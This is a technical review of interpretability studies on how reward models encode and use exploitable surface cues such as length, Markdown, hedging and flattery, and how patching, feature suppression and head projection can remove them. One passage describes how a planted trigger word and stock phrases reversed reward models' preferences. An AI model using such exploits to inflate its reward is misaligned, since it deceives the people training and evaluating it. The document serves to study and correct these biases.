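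There is also evidence that the late appearance is partly real. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined layers at different depths without using the model's own readout. They prompted Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 to grade 1,600 news summaries and passed the internal states through sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. They then counted the features that fired disproportionately on summaries that experts had rated high or low. For coherence in Gemma 3, which has 62 layers, they found none at layer 16, 3 at layer 31, 64 at layer 40 and 74 at layer 53. The pattern in Qwen 3.5 was less regular, with more such features at the lowest layer and a dip at layer 40. These counts don't measure how well a layer separates good summaries from bad ones, but in Gemma at least,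 few features tracked quality in the first half of the network.

These judges write out their grades and have no reward head, but they show a fault much like a readout error. Classifiers that Haldar and colleagues fitted to a few dozen features at layer 53 usually agreed with the experts better than the judge's own score did. For coherence in Gemma 3, agreement was 0.68 for the classifier and 0.50 for the judge's score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Consistency in Gemma was an exception, at 0.56 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge's score.

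### Why patching the first layer has such a large effect

The first MLP processes each word after only one round of attention. Replacing its output at every position comes close to replacing the words themselves, and every later layer builds on the result. One would expect a large effect from almost any two different texts, so the effect doesn't show which difference between them mattered. The pattern also appears outside reward models. *It's How You Ask* (2026) patched whole layers of a 28-layer language model between 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated wording. The change in output was largest, and almost flat, in layers 0 to 7, then declined.

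The size of the effect in Skywork is suspicious too. Swapping everything would turn the run on the chosen answer into a run on the rejected one, and the score would fall by the gap between their scores. The mean gap for helpfulness pairs is 6.4, but patching the first MLP alone lowered the score by 30.3. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, the patched run scored far below both answers. This can be a real effect if other components strongly shift the score in the opposite direction, but it can also happen because the patched run combines one answer's word vectors with the other answer's MLP output, a state no real text produces. The effects of the middle attention steps in the correctness pair are doubtful for the same reason, at about three times the mean gap of 4.5 for that category. Nadaf's library includes a version of patching that flags activations far outside their normal range,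 but the comparison used the ordinary version.

A more serious problem is that the library doesn't align the two answers' tokens. It copies activations position by position until the shorter sequence ends, so the fortieth token of one answer receives the activation of the fortieth token of the other, whatever the two tokens are. The answers also usually differ in length. If the rejected answer is shorter, the copying stops before the chosen answer's last token, which is the only one the head uses. Patching the last MLP then doesn't change the score, and patching other late layers can affect it only through the few attention layers that follow.

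This may explain why late MLPs with large contributions had almost no patching effect. Redundancy can't explain it for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it, so no later layer can compensate. Replacing its output at the last token should move the score by roughly the difference attributed to it. If the 5.60 is the difference between the two answers, a near-zero effect suggests that the patch never reached the last token, so the negative correlations may be due as much to misaligned tokens as to redundancy. The small p-value for the helpfulness pair (0.0002) doesn't resolve this, because it treats 64 components as the sample when there was only one pair of answers.

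### The bias probes have too few pairs

The two answers in each RewardBench pair differ in many ways at once, so no pair isolates an exploit. Nadaf also scored pairs that differed in one cue, but used only three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and flattery, and one for repetition. Skywork penalised the biased version for length, confidence, formatting and flattery. ArmoRM rewarded confidence and formatting, was indifferent to length, and penalised flattery.

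Nadaf reported these results as Cohen's d, the mean score change divided by its standard deviation. With only two pairs, d mostly reflects how similar the two changes are. For example, changes of −2.0 and −2.5 give a d of −6.4, while changes of −1 and −7 give only −0.9 despite their larger mean. The values for flattery, −5.8 for Skywork and −11.9 for ArmoRM, could therefore come from two modest penalties of similar size. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per cue for a reliable claim. Fein and colleagues found that agreement with the user was a persistent problem on larger benchmarks, so two pairs don't justify thinking that Skywork is immune to it. Nadaf also recorded only the final score for these probes and did not trace them through the layers.

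### An experiment that could locate an exploit

A better experiment would use pairs that differ in one cue and have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one text corresponds to the same position in the other. The researcher would run the model on the plain version, replace the residual stream at one layer ℓ and one token t with its value from the version containing the exploit, and compute

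e(ℓ, t) = (r_patched − r_plain) / (r_exploit − r_plain)

A value of 1 means that this one replacement reproduces the exploit's whole gain, and 0 means that it reproduces none of it. Replacing all the changed tokens before the first layer must give 1, because it swaps the whole input. Replacing the last token after the last layer must also give 1, because that token's activation is the head's only input. If either value differs from 1, something is wrong with the patching.

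The useful results lie between these points. The effect should start high at the altered tokens and fall as later tokens pick up the information, while at the last token it should start at zero and rise. The test would then show at which layer the model detects an exploit's cue and at which layer the cue reaches the last token, where the score is computed. Running the same test on real improvements in quality would show whether information about quality passes through the same layers and positions. If it does, a correction there risks removing the model's response to both the exploit and quality.

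*What's in a Name?* (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on language models, replacing real drug names with invented ones and keeping only pairs whose names and full prompts had identical token lengths. In the medical model Meditron3, the effect peaked at layer 4 at the last token of the drug's name and at layer 25 at the last token of the prompt. Whether the effect peaked early or late therefore depended on the token, which a study reporting only layers would have missed. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports a similar test of a model told to write a sentence of a given length. Information about the length reached the token naming the unit at about layer 4, and the model last used it there at layer 18.

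If patching showed no layer with a clearly larger effect than the others, interpreting the result would take further experiments. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched one layer at a time and found no layer that restored the correct answer. The processing could be spread over many layers, or the method could have missed a specific location that matters. Telling these apart requires patching several consecutive layers together or intervening on particular directions in the activations.

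### Later studies that come close

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, ran almost this experiment on judges that write out a rating from 1 to 5. They studied Themis, built on Llama-3-8B, and Prometheus, built on Mistral-7B, each with 32 layers. GPT-4o inserted one of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong name, number or tense, into news summaries and listed the tokens it had changed. The researchers used 200 pairs for each kind of error and repeated the test with three random seeds. They restored clean activations either in a window of six tokens starting at the error or at the last token alone.

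MLPs at the error mattered mainly in layers 0 to 5. In Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 carried the information to the last token, and MLPs then built up the rating, with the largest effect in layer 31, the last layer. Nadaf's patching would have predicted almost no effect from that MLP. In Prometheus, the last MLP also had a strong effect, but in the opposite direction. Late MLPs therefore do matter when the patches are at the token that produces the rating, which strengthens the suspicion that misalignment hid their effect in Skywork.

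Vasava and Jiang also applied the logit lens and found that the rating appeared abruptly at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. These estimates have the same weakness as Nadaf's, since the lens decodes every layer using the last layer's coordinates. The untuned Llama-3-8B showed a similar jump at layer 28, so the late jump may reflect how such networks produce any answer more than what they learned from preference training.

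The results do not transfer directly to exploits, because a wrong name should lower the rating, whereas an exploit raises a score that should not change. The researchers also kept only pairs whose rating changed, which excluded errors that the judges missed.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied real surface cues, again in judges that write out a score. Four of their seven cues were remarks attached to an unchanged answer, such as a note that most reviewers had liked or disliked it. They recorded the last token's state at every layer in three open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one measure of the separation between the states of biased and unbiased inputs rose steadily with depth, while the accuracy of an ordinary classifier peaked in the middle layers. Adding the direction that separates the two groups of states to a clean input reproduced the biased score, and subtracting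 it from a biased input brought the score close to its original value. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

Xu and colleagues chose the layer for each intervention by how well the two kinds of input separated there. Their result shows that a direction at that layer is enough to control the score, but not that the judge normally uses that direction. They leave that question to causal tracing. They steered only cues that lower scores, which had much larger effects than cues that raise scores.

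No one appears to have published a test that traces an exploit by layer and token through a reward model with a scalar head, though most of what such a test needs already exists. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to rewrite preferred responses so that the content stays the same while formatting, wordiness or tone becomes neutral, but it measures sensitivity only from the scores. Liu and colleagues have matched pairs and eight reward models, but they examined only the final hidden state. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports which layers contain neurons correlated with several biases, but it does not trace how a cue travels between tokens. At Nadaf's rate of half an hour per pair, patching all 64 components for 30 pairs would take only 15 hours on one GPU.

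Matching the tokens is harder. Even Liu and colleagues' pairs, which have nearly equal word counts, differed by about 8 tokens on average in the set used to check for length effects. For bold text, a researcher could replace the asterisks with other characters that take up the same number of tokens. Length is harder to isolate because padding always adds tokens. A researcher could compare a padded answer with an equally long one that uses the extra words to say something useful, but that tests the model's response to empty words, not to length. To test length, the researcher could patch only the closing token, which is the same in both versions. This would show when information about length reaches the token that the head reads, but not where the model first encodes the answer's length.

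## Are length and formatting cues encoded in the early layers?

Two research teams concluded in 2026 that reward models encode surface cues such as length and formatting in their early layers. Both teams looked for the parts of a reward model whose activity follows a surface cue, found most of them in the first layers, and then neutralised some of them to see whether the scores improved. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SteerRM* for Markdown, the markup behind headings, lists and bold text. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) covered length and four other cues in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, using a method called CIRM. The two studies provide good evidence that early layers detect these cues, but much weaker evidence that the scoring error happens there, because detecting bold text causes no error until a later step adds it to the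 score.

### Ten features that follow Markdown

Sun and colleagues began with pairs of answers that were meant to differ only in markup. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a question and a Markdown answer, then deleted the markup. After filtering, 500 pairs remained, 125 each on code, mathematics, reasoning and chat. In the sample pair that the researchers print, the words of a heading disappeared along with its markup, but they checked 50 pairs by hand and found no loss of content.

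They ran both answers through the reward model and passed the state at each token through a sparse autoencoder from Llama Scope, a public collection with 131,072 features per layer. For each feature they averaged the activation over an answer's tokens and took the Markdown answer's average minus the plain answer's. A good Markdown feature should show a large difference, and show it in every pair, so they ranked features by

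score = μ / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the mean difference over the 500 pairs, σ is the spread of those differences, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both μ and σ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1 scores about 5, so it ranks above one with a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.4, which scores about 2.

Most of the 100 top-ranked features lay in layers 1 to 3, and the pattern was similar in all six Llama-based reward models. Many clearly detect markup. One in layer 0 fires on a double asterisk wherever it occurs, and one in layer 3 fires on bold text. Others are less specific to markup, such as a layer-1 feature that responds to the headings and code blocks of software documentation.

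To correct the scores, Sun and colleagues set the top ten features to zero, rebuilt a hidden state from the remaining features, and ran the later layers on it. The table shows percentage accuracy on RM-Bench before and after this correction.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
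| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard, where richer style misleads, but fell by 5.1 points on Easy, where it helps, and by only 1.0 point on Normal. The drop on Easy is expected if the model has stopped using style as a shortcut.

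The gap between Easy and Hard is a rough measure of how much a model depends on style. It shrank from about 42 points to about 30, so most of the dependence remained. Length may explain part of what is left. One of the three kinds of Hard comparison pairs a concise correct answer with a longer wrong one in plain text, so the edit has no Markdown to suppress. As Sun and colleagues increased the number of suppressed features in Skywork from 5 to 50, accuracy on the three splits converged, while Normal stayed between 74.0 and 74.9 per cent.

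Sun and colleagues compare the edited model only with the original, so the experiment lacks a control in which Skywork's states are reconstructed by the autoencoder but not edited. Reconstruction alone, with every feature left in, moved Skywork's scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average in these layers. However, random reconstruction errors would push accuracy on every split towards 50 per cent, and Skywork's Hard accuracy rose well past 50 while its Normal accuracy barely moved. Suppressing the Markdown features therefore probably accounts for most of the change.

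The procedure also worked on politeness in a small test. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 plain-text pairs cut Skywork's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0.

### The layers and tokens outside the search

Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32. The Llama Scope autoencoders were trained on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and reproduced the reward model's states poorly beyond layer 9. Within those ten layers, the search found the clearest Markdown features in layers 1 to 3, but it provides no evidence about the other 22.

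The researchers suggest that the autoencoders reconstruct the later layers badly because reward training changed those layers most. But they report in their appendix that the reconstruction error on the reward model closely matched the error on the base model. If that holds at every depth, something other than reward training causes the poor reconstruction in the later layers.

The search had a second limitation because Sun and colleagues excluded special tokens, including the end-of-text marker, from their averages and edits. In many reward models, the head computes the score from that marker. If a late layer gathered the evidence about formatting into a single signal there, the search would have missed it even with perfect autoencoders.

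Later layers can be studied this way too. In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the reward model's own activations, three quarters of the way through the network. They picked the features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses in safety data, and GPT-4o rated most of these as strongly related to safety. On a sample of 100 features, its ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues flipped the labels of the training pairs in which these features differed most, new reward models trained on the data lost much of their accuracy on safety and almost none on chat. These features concern refusals and harmful content, but researchers could use the same method to look for formatting features at that depth.

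### Why subtracting the average difference failed

Sun and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one. At each layer, they subtracted the average difference between the Markdown and plain states from the state of every response. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent across the six models, where guessing would give 50. They conclude that formatting and quality are entangled in the raw states, and that debiasing requires sparse features.

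The comparison can't establish that, because subtracting a constant would fail even if Markdown had an axis entirely to itself. Suppose a Markdown answer sits at 1 on that axis and a plain answer at 0:

| Correction | Markdown answer | Plain answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract the average difference at one layer | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Subtract it at five successive layers | −4 | −5 | 1 |
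| Project the axis out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting d shifts the hidden states of both answers by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. If the researchers had subtracted it from the final hidden state, every score would have dropped by w·d and no ranking would have changed. Subtracting it in earlier layers does change rankings, but only because later layers respond nonlinearly to hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

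The shifts also accumulate. The residual stream carries the first subtraction forward to the next layer. There, the researchers subtract a difference measured on the unedited model, which still includes the first difference, so they subtract that difference twice. The third row of the table assumes that the Markdown difference passes from layer to layer unchanged. In a real network it would change, but the error would be in the same direction.

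Projection, by contrast, removes only as much of the cue as each response contains. Fein and colleagues used it to correct for length without an autoencoder. Sun and colleagues did not try projection in the early layers, so their result does not show whether sparse features are necessary there.

The average accuracies don't show how differently the subtraction affected individual models. Skywork scored 20.8 per cent on Easy, 54.0 on Normal and 81.5 on Hard. It had acquired a strong preference for the plainer answer, even though its average of 52.1 was close to chance. QRM scored between 46 and 50 on all three splits, having lost nearly all its ability to identify the better answer. Both models were close to chance on Normal, so the subtraction also damaged their judgement of content.

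*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) provides better evidence for sparse features. In its experiments, paraphrases, a planted trigger word, and stock phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" reversed reward models' preferences. A classifier given sparse features could tell the altered pairs from ordinary ones, while the difference was nearly invisible in the raw hidden states. Suppressing the affected features also restored the correct preferences better than steering the raw states did. The interventions were made at one layer fixed in advance, so the results don't show at what depth the exploits take effect.

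### Neurons that follow length, bold text and three other cues

Shinoda and colleagues searched every layer, but only at the last token. Their search overlaps little with that of Sun and colleagues and covers most of what the latter left out.

A neuron in this study is a single number in the output of one of a layer's components, such as an MLP or an attention projection. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM has 2.2 million of them, and GRM-gemma2-2B, a smaller reward model, has 1.2 million. On 500 examples from RewardBench, the researchers computed the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and five quantities:

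- the number of characters in the response
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt
- the number of exclamation marks
- the number of bold markers

For each cue, they fixed the neurons most positively and most negatively correlated with it at their median values. Any two responses then have the same values in those neurons, which subtracting a constant would not achieve. They chose the number of neurons by searching over settings, which gave 21,500 in GRM (1.7 per cent of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085 per cent).

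The 1,000 neurons most correlated with each cue were mostly in the early layers of both models, except for word overlap in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that this model's training data included a summarisation dataset, in which responses naturally reuse the prompt's words.

Most of the length neurons were in query projections, which determine which earlier tokens a position attends to. The researchers find this reasonable because the last token can attend to the whole text. But a layer computes its queries before its own attention has gathered information from other tokens. When every response ends in the same marker, the last token's query can vary with length only if attention in an earlier layer has already brought information about length there. This suggests that the information reaches the last token within the first few layers, long before a preference becomes visible along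 w.

A ranking of the strongest correlations can't show where a cue stops being encoded. If 1,000 early neurons have correlations of 0.7 with length, a late layer full of neurons at 0.6 won't appear in the ranking. Later layers may spread the same information over many neurons that also encode content, which lowers each neuron's correlation without losing any of the information. Huo and colleagues' classifiers could still tell verbose from succinct responses using the final hidden state, so the information is still present there.

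The neurons were selected by correlation, and the edit then tested whether they mattered. They hardly did in FsfairX, where accuracy on RewardBench pairs whose better answer is the shorter one rose from 77.93 to 78.02 per cent. The percentages in this column fit a set of 1,210 pairs, which makes the improvement a single pair. GRM's gain on the same pairs, from 89.34 to 89.42 per cent, is also one pair.

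| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM with CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

FsfairX moved slightly in the wrong direction, towards richer style. Shinoda and colleagues also used the models to select the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. In the best-worst pairs that differed in length, the longer response scored higher 63.2 per cent of the time with the unedited FsfairX and 63.4 per cent with CIRM. In GRM, where the edit affected eleven times as many neurons, the figure fell from 54.9 to 51.7 per cent, and the corresponding figure for exclamation marks fell from 67.6 to 61.9 per cent.

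FsfairX did have a length bias to remove. Subtracting 0.001 from its score for every character in the response raised accuracy on the shorter-is-better pairs from 77.93 to 85.12 per cent, and overall RewardBench accuracy from 86.68 to 89.67. It lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the longer answer was better. Shinoda and colleagues count the lack of such a trade-off in favour of CIRM, and policies trained on labels from the edited models did improve on several measures. But CIRM's edits left the models' choices almost unchanged, so a large trade-off was unlikely anyway.

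The effect may be weak because the edit fixed too few neurons, as the researchers suspect for FsfairX, or because it fixed the wrong ones. The score may not depend on those neurons, or their information may also reach the last token by other routes. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Encoding a cue is different from using it

The Markdown features in *SteerRM* come from autoencoders trained on a model that had no preference training, so reward training did not create them. A base language model needs to detect an opening double asterisk in order to write the closing one. These features are not mistakes, because a reward model must detect Markdown to judge whether a response followed an instruction to use a table.

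Reward training added a preference, so a step after the detectors turns detected bold text into a higher score. Suppressing the detectors removes the effect no matter where that step happens, because every later layer depends on them. As with the word count in the earlier toy network, a successful early edit is equally compatible with a fault in the middle layers or in the head.

Sun and colleagues have direct evidence that models can encode a feature similarly but use it differently. They took the ten features chosen on Skywork and suppressed them in the other five models, all of which share the Llama-3.1-8B architecture. In URM, which its developers had fine-tuned from Skywork, Hard accuracy rose from 53.7 to 67.9 per cent and Normal fell by only 1.1 points. In the Tulu model, Hard rose from 33.9 to 62.3, but Easy fell from 91.9 to 54.2 and Normal fell by 10.4 points. The researchers' explanation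 is that the models represent Markdown in the same way but rely on it to different degrees, and that Tulu also used these features to judge clarity or structure.

Skywork's features had a much larger effect on Tulu than the ten chosen on Tulu itself, which raised Hard accuracy by only 10.3 points. This makes sense because the ranking formula doesn't include scores. It ranks features by how closely they track Markdown, and the rest of the network may not use the ones that track it most closely.

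The same distinction appears at the other end of the network. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, leave every layer alone and edit only w. They train a sparse autoencoder of their own on differences between final hidden states, with one feature z assigned to each cue, and compare two directions along which to edit. One is the feature's decoder vector, which is what the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. The other is C = Cov(h, z), the direction in which the whole hidden state tends to move as the feature rises across real responses. Because the score is linear in h,

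Cov(w·h, z) = w·C

and removing the part of w that lies along C leaves a score that no longer varies with z on that data, at least linearly. Removing the part along the decoder vector does not guarantee this, because the rest of the hidden state may change with length as well. On RM-Bench Hard, editing along decoder vectors gained 0.5 points on average over five models, while editing along C gained 6.2. The direction that best describes how a feature encodes the cue was thus a poor guide to how the score used it.

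When Liu and colleagues combined edits for several cues, the gain rose to 8.3 points, about as much as Sun and colleagues obtained from the early layers. A correction can therefore work after the last layer, with all the early detectors intact, but the figures don't show which depth is better because the two teams tested different models and targeted different cues.

Nadaf measured use in a third way, by comparing w with the direction that separates wordy from terse text. The cosine was 0.32 in Skywork and −0.05 in ArmoRM, which suggests that only Skywork's head gives verbosity much weight. These directions are rough, though, because confidence and hedging are near-opposite concepts, yet both had cosines of about 0.25 in Skywork. Their directions probably share some component that represents neither concept. Nadaf also added each direction to the residual stream, and Skywork's score rose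 linearly. For all six concepts tested, the slope was about 2.9 times the cosine, as expected from the dot product alone, so this test adds little information beyond the cosines.

### Choosing features by their effect on the score

An earlier project selected features by their effect on the reward model's score, which neither 2026 study did. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, Logan Riggs examined a reward model built on GPT-J, using autoencoders that Jannik Brinkmann had trained on the reward model itself. Each layer had 32,000 features, too many to remove one at a time, so Riggs used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the score. Riggs then removed the 300 most promising features individually and measured the actual change in score.

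One such feature fires on "know" after "I don't". Removing it raised the score of a response containing the phrase from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses, even when the user needed one. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably. Removing four related features undid only part of that gain in some versions of the test.

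The project does not support the early-layer account. Brinkmann trained autoencoders on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 of GPT-J's 28, and the "I don't know" feature comes from layer 12, near the middle. The later autoencoders gave less interpretable features, and the one at layer 20 left much of the variation in the activations unexplained. A mismatch with a base model can't be the reason, since these autoencoders were trained on the reward model's own activations. Riggs suggests that the activations in a reward model's late layers may not be sums of a few active features. If so, a scarcity of late features would reflect the limits of autoencoders more than where the cue is encoded.

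One reader of the post asked whether the method worked better than the usual practice of reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common and editing a response to check. Riggs thought it could, because it also shows when an edit has changed something unintended, but had not compared the two. Another reader found the features strikingly superficial, which Riggs attributed to a weak model and inconsistent training data. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences.

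Selecting features by their effect on the score would still improve on both later studies. A researcher could train autoencoders at several depths of the reward model, run them on Sun and colleagues' 500 pairs, and rank features by how much of the Markdown bonus disappears when each is removed. That would show whether the detectors in layers 1 to 3 account for most of the bonus, and at which depth the network turns their output into a preference.

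## Can an exploit be removed at the final readout?

Correcting the final readout can often remove exploits based on length and hedged wording. Fein and colleagues project cue directions out of the final hidden state. Liu and colleagues, in *HARVE*, edit the reward head, which amounts to the same correction. They differ in the pairs they use to find the directions and in how much they subtract. HARVE subtracts so much that the model starts to penalise patterns it used to reward.

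### Measuring and deleting a cue

Fein and colleagues use the same recipe for every cue. They take two groups of responses, one with the cue and one without, and compute the direction

p = (mean h with the cue − mean h without it), scaled to length 1

They then subtract a response's component along p, at a strength α that they can vary:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p. To remove several cues at once, they first make the cues' directions perpendicular to each other and then subtract the component along each one.

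The two groups should differ in the cue but not in quality. Otherwise p will partly point along quality, and deleting p will damage the model's judgement. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for image embeddings in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When a cue and the label of interest are correlated, removing the cue's average effect over the whole population either destroys the linear signal for the label or leaves the cue detectable among items with the same label. They fix this by removing the cue's effect within each label.

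Fein and colleagues avoid the problem similarly, by comparing correct answers only with other correct answers. Arithmetic suits this because a solution can grow longer without becoming wrong. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The short and long correct solutions define the length direction.

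In the test, the reward model scores each version of the correct solution against the same incorrect one. If length doesn't affect the scores, both versions should outscore the incorrect solution equally often. The table shows how often each version did so before and after the projection.

| Reward model | Short correct solution preferred (%) | Long correct solution preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
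| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The four newer models penalise length. AllenAI's model picked the correct solution 81.2 per cent of the time when the solution was short, but only 56.2 per cent when it was long. The developers had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect. A traditional length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per word, would make these models worse. Projection works whether the weight on length is positive or negative, because it sets that weight to zero.

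DeBERTa fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent because it had been picking the long correct solutions for their length. When the solutions had similar lengths, it was already doing no better than chance. Removing the weight on length corrected that bias but could not enable the model to judge arithmetic. In Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the gain of 2.1 points was not statistically significant, and most of the original gap of 7.5 points remained.

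A gap can remain after projection without contradicting the mathematics. Projection with α = 1 makes the average scores of the two groups exactly equal on the responses used to fit p. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at detecting a cue if and only if the groups have the same mean. This result covers the reward head, which is a linear map. But He and colleagues note that equal means on the fitting data do not guarantee equal means on new data, and that a score with equal means can still rank one group above the other. Suppose padding adds 1 point to nine answers and takes 9 points from a tenth. Its average effect is zero, but the padded version wins nine comparisons out of ten.

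### Does the length direction work outside arithmetic?

Fein and colleagues applied the arithmetic direction to RewardBench 2, which has a much wider range of prompts. Mean accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. They count this as no meaningful loss because it is within a 5-point margin, but that margin is as wide as the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The average also includes DeBERTa, whose 26.4 per cent is about what guessing would give, so the individual results are more informative. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models stayed within 0.1 points of their original accuracy, while AllenAI's model fell from 79.8 to 77.9 per cent.

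In DeBERTa, the rank correlation between score and length on this benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067, so removing a direction measured on arithmetic also removed most of a general preference for long responses. In AllenAI's model, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues expected some increase because the projection removes a penalty on length, but the correlation was already positive. Longer responses may be better on many of these prompts, in which case a model without a length penalty should score them higher. Alternatively, the model may penalise length in arithmetic and reward it elsewhere, in which case removing the arithmetic direction made its bias on general prompts worse. The correlation alone is not enough to decide between these explanations. For a later test on open-ended prompts, the researchers measured a new length direction from responses to such prompts.

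Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, including benchmark accuracy, can distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that will push a policy towards exploiting a different one.

### Hedging and answer order

For hedged wording, the two groups contain the same answers with and without the hedge. Before the projection, hedging only the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by between 9.4 and 30.6 points. After the projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

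The models still responded to hedging after the projection. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had preferred the unhedged version of a correct answer 99.7 per cent of the time on questions it got right and 98.6 per cent on questions it got wrong. After the projection, those rates fell to 65.4 and 33.7 per cent. A large penalty on every hedge had hidden a smaller, more sensible effect, which made hedging more acceptable where the model was likely to be wrong. The pattern does not hold everywhere, as Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B still preferred the unhedged version 60.8 per cent of the time on arithmetic questions it got wrong.

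The correction also carried over to RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases in which it changed a model's preferred response and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the ones they replaced.

The projection gave weaker results on answer-order bias. The researchers placed the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and measured how much accuracy varied with its position. In DeBERTa, the standard deviation on arithmetic fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The newer models had less bias to remove, and the projection removed little of it. The standard deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI's model and rose from 7.6 to 7.7 for Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

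One possible reason is that an answer's position affects how the model computes its quality. If a model processes option D less thoroughly than option A, its estimate of quality will already be wrong by the final hidden state, and removing position information there would not correct it. A separate test fits this explanation, at least for Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier trained on the model's final hidden states could barely detect the position of the chosen answer, so the projection had little position information to remove along any one direction.

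### When projecting the state and editing the head are equivalent

The earlier identity between the two corrections covered a single direction with α = 1. It extends to several directions and any α. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto all the chosen directions. Because P is symmetric, w·(Ph) equals (Pw)·h, and therefore

w·(h − αPh) + b = (w − αPw)·h + b

The left side is the score from a projected state, and the right side is the score from HARVE's edited head. With the same directions, HARVE at α = 1 therefore gives the same score as the projection that Fein and colleagues use for length, hedging and position. The teams use different numerical routines to combine directions, but P is the same either way because it depends only on the space the directions span.

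The equality requires a linear head, and the projection must act on the vector that the head multiplies, after the final normalisation. Suppose an engineer projects with α = 1 just before the normalisation instead. The projection shortens the vector, and the normalisation then divides by this smaller size. Apart from the constant b, the score grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − f)

where f is the fraction of the vector's squared length that lay along the cue. At f = 0.02 the factor is only 1.01, but at f = 0.36 it is 1.25. Since f differs between responses, no single change to w can reproduce the result.

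The choice between the methods is therefore practical. Editing the head adds no computation and needs no extra code when the model runs. Projecting the state lets a developer switch off the correction for some prompts, such as when the user asks for a long answer.

### HARVE uses the pairs that fooled the model

Liu and colleagues measure their directions on pairs in which one response is worse. They use 157 training pairs from the professional part of RewardHackBench and repeat the following steps for each reward model:

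1. Score the training pairs and select the three or four patterns on which the model does worst.
2. Within each pattern, keep only the pairs in which the model scores the hacked response higher.
3. Average the shift from the sound response's final hidden state to the hacked one's, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction v for the pattern.
4. Build the matrix P that projects onto the space spanned by these directions.
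5. Replace the head with w_new = w − αPw.

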